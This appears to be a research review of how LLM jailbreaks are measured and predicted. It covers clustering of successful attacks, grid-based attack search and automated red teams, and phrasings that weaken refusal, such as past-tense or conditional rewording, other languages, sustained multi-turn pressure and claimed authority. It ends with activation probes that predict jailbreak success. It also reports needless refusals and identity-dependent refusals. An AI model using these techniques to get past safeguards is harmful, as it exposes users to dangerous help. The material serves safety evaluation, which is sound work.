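In *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2023) compared four clustering procedures on AttaQ, a dataset of harmful questions that they built at IBM. Some of the questions are opening messages from successful attacks in Anthropic's data. A language model wrote others from a list of general concerns, such as deception and substance abuse. For the rest, the researchers took 94 offences from Wikipedia and had a model list the actions involved in each, then write questions that someone planning those actions might ask.

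A scoring model rates each answer for harmlessness, h, from 0 (harmful) to 1 (harmless). Three of the procedures use HDBSCAN or a variant of it. This algorithm groups points in dense regions, determines the number of clusters from the data, and leaves scattered points unassigned.

The simplest procedure, cluster then filter, groups all the attacks by meaning and keeps the clusters with a low median h. It includes the failed attacks, so success is measured against all attempts. But it can miss a narrow weakness inside a large cluster. If a cluster contains 200 attacks about theft, and the 40 about gift cards succeed while the other 160 fail, the median h is high and the filter discards the whole cluster.

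Filter-then-cluster removes the failed attacks and groups the rest, much as Perez and colleagues did. It would find the gift cards, but it would also present the 100 successful drug prompts from the earlier example as a vulnerable region, because it has removed the 1,900 failures around them.

Kour and colleagues designed the other two procedures to avoid these errors. One of them puts harm into the distance itself:

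d(i, j) = semantic distance + 0.1(hᵢ + hⱼ)

If two prompts lie 0.15 apart in meaning and both drew harmful answers, with h = 0.1 each, the new distance between them is 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.17. If neither did, with h = 0.9 each, it is 0.15 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.33. The adjustment separates failed attacks much more than successful ones, so the dense regions that remain should consist mostly of successes.

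Using the fused distance is a softer way of filtering out failed prompts. The distance between two successful prompts is 0.17 whether there are no failed prompts near them or a thousand. The drug prompts would therefore still look like a dense group of successes, and the fused distance would still leave out the total number of attempts needed to calculate their success rate.

The last procedure, homogeneity-preserving clustering, keeps meaning and harm separate. Every attack starts as its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly takes the two clusters that are closest in meaning and merges them only if their harm scores are similar enough. It measures the increase in spread as

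Δ = (nᵢ + nⱼ) · Var(merged) − nᵢ · Var(i) − nⱼ · Var(j)

where nᵢ and nⱼ are the cluster sizes and Var is the variance of h within a cluster. A merger goes ahead if Δ is below 0.01. Merging stops when the closest clusters are at least 0.2 apart, and the algorithm discards clusters with fewer than 10 members.

The rule is stricter than it looks. The formula simplifies to

Δ = nᵢnⱼ / (nᵢ + nⱼ) · (mean hᵢ − mean hⱼ)²

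Two single prompts with h = 0.1 and h = 0.2 can merge because Δ is only 0.005, but for h = 0.1 and h = 0.9, Δ is 0.32, which is too large. Larger clusters need closer means to merge. The means must differ by less than about 0.045 for two clusters of ten, and by less than 0.02 for two clusters of fifty. This probably explains why the procedure produces many small clusters.

The paper's description of its clustering method also doesn't match its printed algorithm, which matters to anyone reproducing the work. The text says "complete linkage", which normally defines the distance between two clusters as the distance between their two farthest members. The algorithm averages the distances over all pairs of members, which is average linkage. Complete linkage with the same 0.2 limit would generally give tighter clusters.

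Kour and colleagues ran all four procedures on five models available in 2023. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the average harmlessness of the five most harmful clusters, so a lower number means the procedure found more harmful clusters. The second is the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the clusters match AttaQ's seven topic labels. It is 0 for arbitrary groups and 1 for a perfect match.

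| Model (2023) | Cluster then filter | Filter then cluster | Fused distance | Homogeneity-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-Instruct 7B | 0.45 / 0.18 | 0.31 / 0.27 | 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.13 / 0.30 |
| Flan-UL2 20B | 0.31 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.13 | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.16 / 0.16 |
| GPT-NeoXT 20B | 0.56 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.06 | 0.35 / 0.06 | 0.33 / 0.25 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.55 / 0.25 | 0.09 / 0.22 | 0.27 / 0.33 |
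| Llama-2 70B | 0.74 / 0.18 | 0.67 / 0.06 | 0.79 / 0.04 | 0.58 / 0.24 |

Homogeneity-preserving clustering scored best on both measures for three of the five models. On Flan-UL2, cluster-then-filter matched the topic labels slightly better. The fused distance found clusters in Falcon that were much more harmful, but it sometimes found no clusters.

The harmlessness scores are weak evidence, because a procedure that separates harmful answers from harmless ones will produce some very harmful clusters. If 20 attacks on a topic succeed and 180 fail, the variance rule can put the 20 in a separate cluster with an attack success rate near 100%, even though the rate for the topic is 10%. Johnson and colleagues described the same problem for image models. Of the four procedures, only cluster-then-filter keeps the failed attacks in the group it reports.

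Agreement with topic labels is a more independent test, but it measures whether the clusters make sense as topics, and Kour and colleagues argue that vulnerable regions cut across those topics. The cluster names also need checking. One cluster found in MPT-Instruct is named for stealing without getting caught, but it includes a request for pranks to play on a rival at work.

AttaQ also has a selection problem. The researchers took attacks from Anthropic's data that the crowdworkers had rated as successful and kept the 500 with the worst answers. They also filtered some of the generated questions to keep the hardest. A failure rate on AttaQ, even with every prompt counted, therefore describes only prompts already selected for difficulty. Finding a weak region in one model also reveals little about another, since the correlation between two models' scores never exceeded 0.26.

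### Comparing failures with nearby successes

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that uses correct answers to work out what a cluster of failures has in common. The system, ProbeLLM, tests models on general knowledge, reasoning and programming questions with checkable answers. It therefore finds mistakes rather than jailbreaks, but its way of describing failures could also work for jailbreaks.

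ProbeLLM writes its own test questions and arranges them in a tree, where each new question grows out of an earlier one. It can look for a new topic or try a small variation on a question it already has. To decide where to go next from a question u, it scores each follow-up v as

E(v) / N(v) + β √(log N(u) / N(v))

where N counts how often the search has expanded a question and E counts how many of those expansions led to a wrong answer. The first term favours places where the model keeps failing, and the second favours places the search has neglected. The constant β sets the balance.

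When the search ends, a language model describes what went wrong in each failure. ProbeLLM embeds this description together with the question, so two questions about chemistry can land in different clusters if the tested model made different kinds of mistake on them. HDBSCAN then clusters only the failures, so up to this point the method is filter-then-cluster with better embeddings.

After clustering, ProbeLLM picks about three typical failures from the middle of each larger cluster and several from its edge, and pairs each edge case with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. It gives all of these to a language model, which writes the cluster's description. Given only failures about spectroscopy, the language model might describe the tested model as bad at physics. Including a nearly identical question that the tested model got right forces a narrower description.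 Huang and colleagues warn that without the edge cases the description tends to claim too much, and that without the correct answers the language model can't identify what separates failure from success.

The clusters are moderately stable. When the researchers varied HDBSCAN's settings, pairs of failures that were clustered together under at least one setting were clustered together under 55 to 82% of settings on average, depending on the target model. HDBSCAN left 32 to 51% of failures unclustered in the five models for which the researchers report this figure.

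A few correct answers help show where a failure begins and ends, but not how often it occurs. ProbeLLM's error rates don't show this either, because its search is designed to find errors. Llama-3.1-8B got 86% of the questions wrong in the search that started from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but that figure reflects the search as much as the model.

Huang and colleagues found that the number of clusters rises with a model's error rate, with a correlation of 0.86, and take this as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways. But each model faced 500 test questions, so a model with a higher error rate also gave the algorithm more errors to cluster, which could itself produce more clusters. Llama-3.1-8B made about 400 errors and had 19 clusters, while DeepSeek-V3.2 made about 210 and had 10. Clustering an equal number of errors from each model would show whether weaker models do fail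 in more varied ways.

### Maps that keep the worst prompt

Another approach is to fix the regions in advance and search for attacks in as many of them as possible. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) divide prompts into a 25 × 25 grid. One axis runs from direct requests to metaphorical or hypothetical ones, and the other from no claim of authority to a strong expert or administrator persona. A language model scores each prompt on both axes. The search starts from 100 prompts, alters them over 15,000 rounds, and keeps the most harmful result in each cell. Researchers call this a quality-diversity search because it looks for attacks that are both strong and varied.

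Two other language models score each response in 10 categories of harm, and the prompt gets the highest category score. Munshi and colleagues count a cell as vulnerable if its best attack scores above 0.5.

| Target | Cells filled | Vulnerable cells | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 (94%) | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 (64%) | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 |

Llama-3-8B's map shows vulnerability almost everywhere, except in a few narrow bands at particular levels of authority. On GPT-OSS-20B's map, the vulnerable cells cluster among fairly direct requests with little or moderate authority, and along the edge where the claim of authority is strongest. GPT-5-Mini's map is flat, and no attack method that the researchers tried on it scored above 0.50.

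Spreading the search over a grid reduces the bias towards popular topics, at least along the two chosen axes. But each cell records a maximum and not a failure rate. The search made about 15,000 attempts on Llama-3-8B and filled 394 cells, or 38 attempts per cell. If the model failed on 5% of prompts everywhere, and the attempts were spread evenly, the share of cells with at least one success would be

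1 − 0.95³⁸ ≈ 86%

A model that refuses most attacks can therefore still produce a nearly solid red map. The map is useful for showing that a persistent attacker can succeed in almost every cell, but it doesn't predict whether the next prompt in a cell will succeed. Storing the number of attempts and successes for each cell would take almost no extra effort and would make it possible to calculate a success rate.

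The share of vulnerable cells also depends on the search. Munshi and colleagues gave the same budget to PAIR, an older method in which a language model repeatedly revises one attack. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 395 cells and found 73 of them (18%) vulnerable, compared with 64% for the quality-diversity search. Neither figure is the model's true share. PAIR also filled at least 168 cells that the other search left empty, so an empty cell doesn't show that the model is safe there. In a smaller experiment with 3,000 queries per run, three runs on Mistral Large 3 found an average of 146 vulnerable cells, with a standard deviation of 77.

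Changing the denominator can even reverse the conclusion about a defence. Munshi and colleagues put a model in front of Llama-3-8B that rewrote incoming prompts to make them safer. The vulnerable share of filled cells fell only from 94% to 91.5%, which the researchers cite as evidence that such defences can't remove the weak regions. But the number of filled cells fell from 394 to about 117, so the number of vulnerable cells fell by 71%, from 370 to about 107. That drop deserves more attention than the 2.5-point one, although it is unclear whether the defence made the other cells safe or just harder for the search to reach.

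### What clusters add to an automated red team

Current red-teaming systems can run thousands of attacks in a day, so their results need some kind of summary. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built at Capital One, an American bank. It draws on other researchers' collections of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics for disguising them. In each round, a small neural network picks a promising combination, an attacker model turns it into a prompt, a judge scores the target's response, and the network learns from the score.

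Against Llama-3-70B, random combinations succeeded in 8.8% of 10,000 rounds. The adaptive system reached 15.5% with a cautious setting that favoured exploration, and 45% with an aggressive one. Zymet and colleagues ran HDBSCAN on the successes from the cautious setting and found 14 groups of requests, including fraud and privacy violations, and 9 families of tactics, including role-play and fictional framing. The clusters reduce about 1,500 successful attacks to a list that a safety team can read and use to choose training examples.

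The neural network chooses attacks directly from embeddings, without using the clusters, but its results offer some indirect support for clustering. Zymet and colleagues found that the network learned faster and succeeded more often with embeddings from a model trained to place similar sentences close together than with embeddings from a model without that training. The system blocks any combination that has already worked, so the network could not succeed by repeating itself. Success on one prompt must therefore carry some information about prompts with similar meanings, which is what clustering relies on.

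As the search gets better at finding failures, its clusters become a worse guide to where failures are common. With the aggressive setting, the average similarity between successful requests rose from 0.15 to 0.24 because the system kept returning to themes that had worked. A large cluster may therefore mark the model's weakest point, or just a weak point that the search found early.

The random run avoids this problem because it chose requests without regard to earlier results. A developer could sort all 10,000 attempts into the 14 groups of requests and divide successes by attempts in each. With about 700 attempts per group, a failure rate near 9% would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. A red team could use the adaptive search to find candidate groups and a smaller random sample to measure their failure rates.

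Even then, the rates would describe the collected requests, not the requests users send. Perez and colleagues advise looking at small groups of failures as well as large ones, because a kind of question an attacker rarely generates may be common once the model is in use.

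## Attributes of the prompt that predict a failure to refuse

The successful attacks in a cluster may share a topic, a tone and a template, so the cluster's failure rate doesn't show which of these matters. To find out, researchers take one request, change a single attribute, and compare the answers. They have done this for grammar, language, earlier turns of the conversation, and what users say about themselves.

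### Questions about the past

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 1% of the original requests, 57% of the rewritten ones on the first attempt, and 88% of them at least once in 20 attempts. The last figure was 65% when a second judge scored the responses. Questions about the future worked less well, reaching 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 88% and 53% for the past tense.

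Rewriting the requests in the past tense also turned them from commands into questions. A question about how people once did something may also require less than the original command did. The attack succeeded on about 80% of requests to OpenAI's o1 models by the main judge's count, but the answers tended to contain less specific information.

### Eight forms of one request

Klerings and colleagues tested the changes separately, using the same 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on related subjects, all phrased as commands. A language model rewrote each request in seven other forms, and the researchers checked the grammar by hand. For example, "Explain how to bake bread" could become a question in the present, past or future tense, a passive question, a statement ("I would like to know how to bake bread"), a conditional ("If someone wanted to bake bread, how would they do it?") or a noun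 phrase ("The method for baking bread"). They tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and counted an attack as successful if at least one of ten answers was harmful.

The conditional was the most successful form on all 16 models. Compared with commands, it raised attack success by between 15 points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B). Choosing the most successful of seven forms after seeing the results slightly exaggerates the gap, but the same form is unlikely to come first on all 16 models by chance. Larger models were not reliably safer, and in three of the eight families the gap grew with size. Turning a command into a present-tense question raised attack success, and putting the question in the past tense raised it further, so the past-tense attack had combined the effects of both changes.

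Sampling ten answers makes the gap look larger than a single user would find it. On Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model that the researchers used to look for the cause, the gap between commands and conditionals was 60 points with ten answers per prompt and 24 points with one. With one answer, the model complied with this many of the 100 harmful requests in each form:

| Form | Harmful requests answered |
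|---|---|
| Conditional | 24 |
| Noun phrase | 21 |
| Past question | 17 |
| Future question | 12 |
| Present question | 11 |
| Passive question | 10 |
| Statement | 2 |
| Command | 0 |

Ranking all 800 prompts by form alone, in the order of the table, gives an AUC of about 0.71 for predicting which ones the model will answer. This figure is slightly too high because the order comes from the same data. It is respectable for a predictor that ignores what the request is about, but the model still refused 76 of the 100 conditionals.

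### Whether the models still detect harm

A model might answer a conditional because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm and fails to refuse. To distinguish these, Klerings and colleagues averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens and computed the centre of the harmful prompts and the centre of the benign ones, using 70% of the commands. They then scored new prompts by

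s(h) = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_benign)

where h is the prompt's average activation at one layer, the two μ are the centres, and cos is cosine similarity. A prompt counts as harmful if its score, averaged over layers, is at least zero. The probe was right about 70% of the time on the remaining commands, and about as often on the same requests in the other seven forms. Attack success varied widely between those forms, so the researchers concluded that grammar disrupts refusal and leaves the recognition of harm intact.

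The evidence that recognition of harm stays intact is weaker than the evidence for the gap in refusals. The probe's 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, leaves a lot of harm undetected in every form. Each split also leaves only about 60 test requests per form, too few to detect a drop of several points, and the probe may depend partly on wording. In the HARC study, attacks that reworded the request did lower the harm signal at the instruction's last token. Those attacks were different, though, and an average over all tokens may preserve information lost at the last one.

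### Tracing refusal back to an imperative feature

Klerings and colleagues next looked for the part of Gemma-2 2B that connects grammar to refusal. They measured the refusal signal R as the activation's projection onto the refusal direction at layer 15, at the last token of the prompt. For each sparse autoencoder feature in the first five layers, they computed

gᵢ = dᵢ · ∇R

where dᵢ is the feature's direction and ∇R is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the early activation raises R fastest. A high gᵢ means that strengthening feature i slightly should make refusal more likely. They averaged this over harmful conditionals that the model had answered. On prompts that the model already refuses firmly, the signal can be saturated, and small changes reveal little about what produced it.

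Many features could affect refusal without relating to grammar, so the researchers compared each feature's average activation on commands and on conditionals from unrelated text, including television dialogue. For each layer, they took the 50 features with the highest gᵢ among those more active on commands, read their automatically generated labels, and picked the ones that seemed to concern grammar or phrasing.

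The strongest feature was the imperative feature in layer 5. Amplifying it made the model refuse every harmful request it had previously answered. Random features had a much weaker effect (18%), so not just any disturbance of the same size would produce this result. This doesn't show that grammar is special, because the researchers had selected the imperative feature for its expected effect on refusal and tuned how strongly to amplify it, then reused that setting for the random features. A harder test would use features with equally high gᵢ that don't respond to grammar.

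Eight other features with labels about instructions, obligations or requests induced refusal in 78% to 98% of cases, so the imperative feature is probably one of several that carry the signal. Similar features in Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B induced refusal in 97% and 98% of cases when amplified.

Amplifying the feature also made Gemma-2 2B refuse benign requests designed to resemble harmful ones. It refused between 49% and 66% of those it had previously answered, depending on their form. Three unmodified models refused 1% or less of 60 everyday prompts phrased as commands. Klerings and colleagues therefore compare refusal to a soft AND gate, which responds most strongly when a request both seems harmful and is phrased as a command.

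### Training data and retraining

Developers teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse in the same stage of training, so an imbalance in the data for that stage could explain the link. In the public training data for three model families, Klerings and colleagues classified the last sentence of each user prompt as a command or a question. Commands made up 81% to 87% of these sentences across the three stages of Olmo-3's training, 60% to 82% for Tulu-3, and 59% and 81% in the two stages for Apertus.

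To test whether the data causes the gap, they took the version of Llama-3.1-8B without safety training and trained it on a tenth of Tulu-3's first-stage data. One run had no safety examples. In the other two, safety examples made up 1% of the data, all phrased as commands in one run and spread across all eight forms in the other. The table gives attack success over ten attempts.

| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
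|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Noun phrase | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

Safety examples phrased as commands eliminated successful attacks phrased as commands, but lowered the success rate of attacks phrased as conditionals by only 5 points. Safety examples with mixed phrasings lowered that rate to 8%. Klerings and colleagues describe this as cutting the worst-case rate from 85% to 8%, but the worst-case rate fell only to 23%, because commands became the worst form after retraining. That is still a large improvement, and scores on four tests of general ability stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that commands became riskier because the mixed run contained fewer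 safety examples phrased as commands, while the rest of the training data still rewarded the model for obeying commands.

The comparison doesn't include needless refusals, which can be a serious drawback of this kind of repair. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on data in which 5% of the examples were refusals of past-tense requests, the past-tense attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but refusals of borderline but harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. With 2% refusals in the data, the attack succeeded 24% of the time and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests.

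The grammar results come from 100 harmful requests, all in English, and one judge. The judge agreed with a human on 91.7% of 120 responses, but in nine of its ten errors it labeled compliance as refusal, so the true attack success rates may be somewhat higher. No model had more than 70 billion parameters, the search for features used models of 8 billion or fewer, and the retraining used a single model. The gap might be smaller in today's largest commercial models, which have had much more safety training.

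### The language of the prompt

Earlier studies found that models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with little training data, such as Swahili or Javanese. A raw failure rate for Swahili can't show whether the model is weak, the language is hard for it, or a few prompts were mistranslated. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations using item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the students are language models, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

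The probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

P(safe) = sigmoid( αᵢ [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] )

where θⱼ is the model's general robustness and δⱼL adjusts it for the language. On the other side, βᵢ is how hard the prompt is in English, γL is the extra difficulty of the language for all prompts, and τᵢL is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor αᵢ measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. For English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

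Suppose α = 2, θ = 1 and β = 0. In English the model responds safely with probability sigmoid(2), or 88%. If another language adds γ = 0.2 and the prompt adds τ = 0.6, with δ = 0, the probability falls to sigmoid(0.4), or 60%. Most of the drop comes from the prompt.

The data alone can't fully separate γ from τ, because adding 0.5 to a language's γ and subtracting 0.5 from every prompt's τ gives the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose 40 prompts that behave similarly across languages and hold τ close to zero for those prompts. For the remaining prompts, their method pulls τ towards zero unless the data clearly support a larger value.

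One study tested 16 commercial models on 315 prompts, each in 10 languages. Most models were run at several randomness settings, which made 61 configurations, and each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, for a total of 1.9 million responses. English was the least safe language for 22 configurations, which were all 16 of xAI's Grok, all 4 of DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 of Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22% of the English prompts and 12% of the Bengali ones. Almost none of this difference came from failure to understand Bengali, since correcting for that changed the rates by less than a percentage point. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier work would predict. On a second set of prompts, English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations, though more of those 22 were GPT models and fewer were Grok.

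Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it mattered for some extreme cases. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car became a question about how to warm one up, so a model that answers it may not have failed. Native speakers found that 12 of 30 accurately translated prompts with extreme τ involved something unfamiliar in the target culture or sounded less threatening there.

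Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the formula predicts responses left out of the fitting. The table compares its AUC with that of simpler rules.

| Predictor | Random responses | New language | New model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate for the language | 0.529 | 0.500 | 0.541 |
| Average rate for the model | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.500 |
| Rate for the prompt in that language | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.863 |
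| Formula without τ | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.807 |
| Full formula | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.834 |

Language alone predicts barely better than guessing, because it makes some models safer and others less safe. It is more useful combined with the prompt: adding τ raises the AUC on random responses from 0.887 to 0.939. A new language has no data for estimating τ, and both versions of the formula score 0.875. Their accuracy there comes from data on the same models and prompts in other languages. A simple rule, such as how often the same prompt drew unsafe answers in the other nine languages, might be nearly as accurate, but the comparison didn't include one. For a new model family, the prompt's failure rate in the same language predicted failures better than the full formula did.

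### Earlier turns of the conversation

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models on two harmful requests, with a second copy of each model playing a user who kept pressing. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, depending on the model and request. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the 51st it was 15% to 44%.

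The simulated user might have become more skilful over time, so the researchers also had the judge label the user's messages. The messages generally became safer as the assistant's replies became less safe, which suggests that the earlier conversation matters as well as the latest message. But a follow-up question can look harmless and still pursue the original goal. The experiment also can't separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure, because every long conversation was an attack. Separating them would require equally long harmless conversations that end with a harmful request.

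Two other studies suggest that length alone is not the cause. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded the context of AI agents with extra text and found that refusals changed unpredictably, rising sharply for some models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested the same 60 requests on nine commercial models, varying what came before each request. The requests asked for a negative opinion about a class of institutions, such as which one deserved a particular accusation. Asking a harmless factual question first made all nine models less likely to comply, by about 18 points on average.

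Jordan also tried a sales technique in which the user first makes a larger request, lets the model refuse it, and then asks for less. Compliance rose from 29% to 66% for Anthropic's Opus 5 but fell from 25% to 2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a rule fitted to one model would give the wrong prediction for the other. On refused requests from public benchmarks, the technique produced no significant gain in any of the six models Jordan tested, so its success with opinions doesn't make it a general jailbreak.

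The kind of follow-up also predicts whether a model gives unsafe guidance. *TAF-MED* (2026) studied 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. Unsafe guidance rose from 26% of first replies to 63% of second replies, then fell to 53% of third replies. When the first reply was safe, follow-ups that compared the user with other people led to unsafe second replies 80% of the time, against 22% for questions about obtaining medicines. One model gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini (26% against 34%), but 96% of its conversations that began safely later turned unsafe, against 71% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Testing only first replies would therefore have ranked that model as safer than GPT-5.4 Mini, although it was less safe for users who persisted.

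### What users say about themselves

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, built illegal requests from Chinese and US court cases and repeated each request with different statements about the user. In the US cases, GPT-4o and o3-mini gave safe answers about 4 or 5 percentage points less often to users described as non-White. Across both countries, the rate of safe answers was roughly 3 to 5 percentage points lower for users described as non-religious. Gender made no significant difference. Older users received less safe answers in the Chinese cases, but age made no significant difference in the US cases.

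With thousands of requests per group, a 4-point gap can be statistically significant and still be of little use for predicting the next answer. The type of crime was a better predictor in the same study. Answers about non-violent crimes were about 6 to 15 points less safe than answers about violent ones.

A user's stated identity also affects whether models refuse harmless requests. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found 706 prompts that a model completed for some stated identities but not for others. The difference between users who said they were Black and users who said they were White was highly significant. Random variation between answers would produce some such prompts, but not a consistent difference between the groups. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that needless refusals depended most on the choice of model, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt.

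The user's stated purpose can matter much more than identity. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asked models to run experiments on other AI systems that raised concerns about those systems' welfare, and changed only the sentence that explained why. Claude declined or removed the harmful part in 15% to 17% of cases when the user gave a research purpose, and in 51% when the user said the experiment was not for research. For Kimi, a Chinese model, the figures were 13% to 18% and 55%. Greater caution without a research purpose is reasonable, but a user can falsely claim one, and the model has only the user's word for it.

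## Predicting jailbreak success from a model's activations

A prompt's grammar, its language and the earlier turns of the conversation can change a model's answer only by changing the model's activations. A researcher with access to the activations can therefore train a probe on them to predict whether a jailbreak will succeed, without having to guess which attribute of the prompt matters.

### Training a probe on outcomes

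The researcher runs a set of attack prompts through the model, and a judge labels each response as harmful (y = 1) or not (y = 0). The researcher also stores the activation x at each prompt's last token, either from one layer or averaged over all layers. In most language models, a token's activation can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. The researcher then trains a probe on most of the prompts to predict y from x and tests it on the rest.

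For a logistic regression probe, ŷ = sigmoid(w · x + w₀), training chooses w and w₀ to minimize

L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log ŷᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − ŷᵢ)]

which penalizes confident mistakes most. If an attack succeeded, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.3.

In a linear probe, each number in the activation always counts in the same direction. Suppose an encoded request succeeds only if the model manages to decode it, while a reworded request succeeds only if the model fails to register what it is really about. A strong internal signal of the request's true meaning would then make success more likely in one case and less likely in the other, and no single weight could capture both. A small neural network can. The one that Kirch and colleagues use has a hidden layer of eight units:

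ŷ = sigmoid(v · max(0, Ux + b) + c)

Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the activation and outputs zero if the sum is negative, so it can respond to one kind of prompt and output zero for the others. This more flexible network needs more data to train because it has more parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B, it has about 32,800, compared with 4,097 for logistic regression.

### Thirty-five attacks on five models

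Kirch and colleagues applied 35 types of attack to 300 harmful requests and also ran each request in its plain form, which they count as 10,800 attempts in total. The attacks include personas, encodings, fake example dialogues, and instructions to begin the answer in a certain way. They used the HarmBench classifier to judge the responses.

For each model, the researchers built a sample of half successes and half failures and used 80% of it for training. They split the sample at random, so every attack type appeared in both parts. The accuracies below are for probes trained on activations averaged over all layers.

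| Model | Median success rate across attack types | Success rate of the best attack type | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2% | 14% | above 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 40% | above 80% |
| Gemma-7B | 4% | 35% | at least 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10% | above 60% | at least 70% |
| Ministral-8B | 26% | above 90% | above 80% |

Guessing would be 50% accurate on a balanced sample, though real traffic is far from balanced. The neural networks were only modestly more accurate than logistic regression, but they were more likely to work on activations from a layer they weren't trained on.

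Some of these figures are based on little data. If Llama-3.2-3B's overall success rate was close to its median of 2%, only about 220 attempts succeeded. The balanced sample would then contain about 430 prompts and the test set about 86, so an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of roughly 8 points.

A probe could also score well only by recognizing the attack type. Suppose 5 of the 36 forms of each request succeed 30% of the time and the other 31 succeed 1% of the time. The five strong forms would account for 83% of the successes and 10% of the failures. A rule that predicts success for those five forms and failure for the rest would be right on 86% of a sample with equal numbers of successes and failures, even though it can't distinguish between requests in the same form.

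Kirch and colleagues tested for this by training probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and testing them on the tenth, leaving out each attack in turn. Mean accuracy was typically below 70%, few probes exceeded 80%, and many did worse than guessing. Only the probes for Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety training, transferred consistently better. Those probes also had far more successful jailbreaks to learn from, perhaps 2,800 if the model's overall success rate was near the median, so dataset size may explain part of the difference.

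A probe that had learned nothing useful would score around 50%, so results well below that need another explanation. The same signal may indicate success for one attack and failure for another. Chua and colleagues found that successful persona attacks leave a model's harm signal high, while successful rewording attacks lower it. A probe trained on rewording attacks could therefore learn that a low harm signal means success and make the wrong predictions for persona attacks. Alternatively, the probe may rank the new prompts correctly but score nearly all of them above 0.5, or nearly all below. AUC could distinguish between these two explanations because it ignores the cut-off, but accuracy can't. Small samples will also have produced some of the low scores, since an attack that succeeds on 10% of 300 requests gives only 30 successes.

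Harmful compliance rose when Kirch and colleagues shifted activations in the direction their probes associated with jailbreak success, and fell when they shifted them in the direction associated with failure. This is evidence that the probes had found something that affects whether a model complies.

### Harm scores that rank attacks backwards

Developers of many proposed jailbreak filters train a score to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, without using labels for which attacks succeeded, and expect it to catch the attacks that work. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation on 100 harmful requests, each written plainly and in a jailbreak wrapper from one of five families. The wrappers raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers from 5% to 27%.

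Their score uses attention weights, which determine how much information the model carries from one token to another. They insert a short artificial sequence near the start of the prompt, measure the attention weight from the final token to that sequence in different parts of the model, and train a classifier on these measurements to recognize harmful prompts. The sequence gives them the same reference point in every prompt, so the wrapper doesn't change where they take the measurement.

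On wrapped prompts, the classifier's score separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.803. Its AUC for predicting which of the 100 wrapped harmful requests would succeed was 0.220, far below chance. The successful attacks generally had lower harm scores than the failed ones. This is expected if a model refuses the requests it represents as most harmful, since the ones it answers will then have a weaker harm signal.

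Luo and colleagues set a filter to block about 5% of harmless prompts. It blocked 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway and 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. It still stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would for the same number of harmless prompts blocked. Flipping the score would predict which harmful prompts succeed with an AUC of 0.78, but a filter that blocked the prompts that scored least harmful would mostly block ordinary users.

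The researchers computed the score on three models and compared each version with the outcomes on all three. The reversal appeared in six of the nine combinations, where the AUC was clearly below 0.5. No combination had an AUC clearly above 0.5. The AUC was close to 0.5 on Mistral, which already answered 68% of the plain harmful requests.

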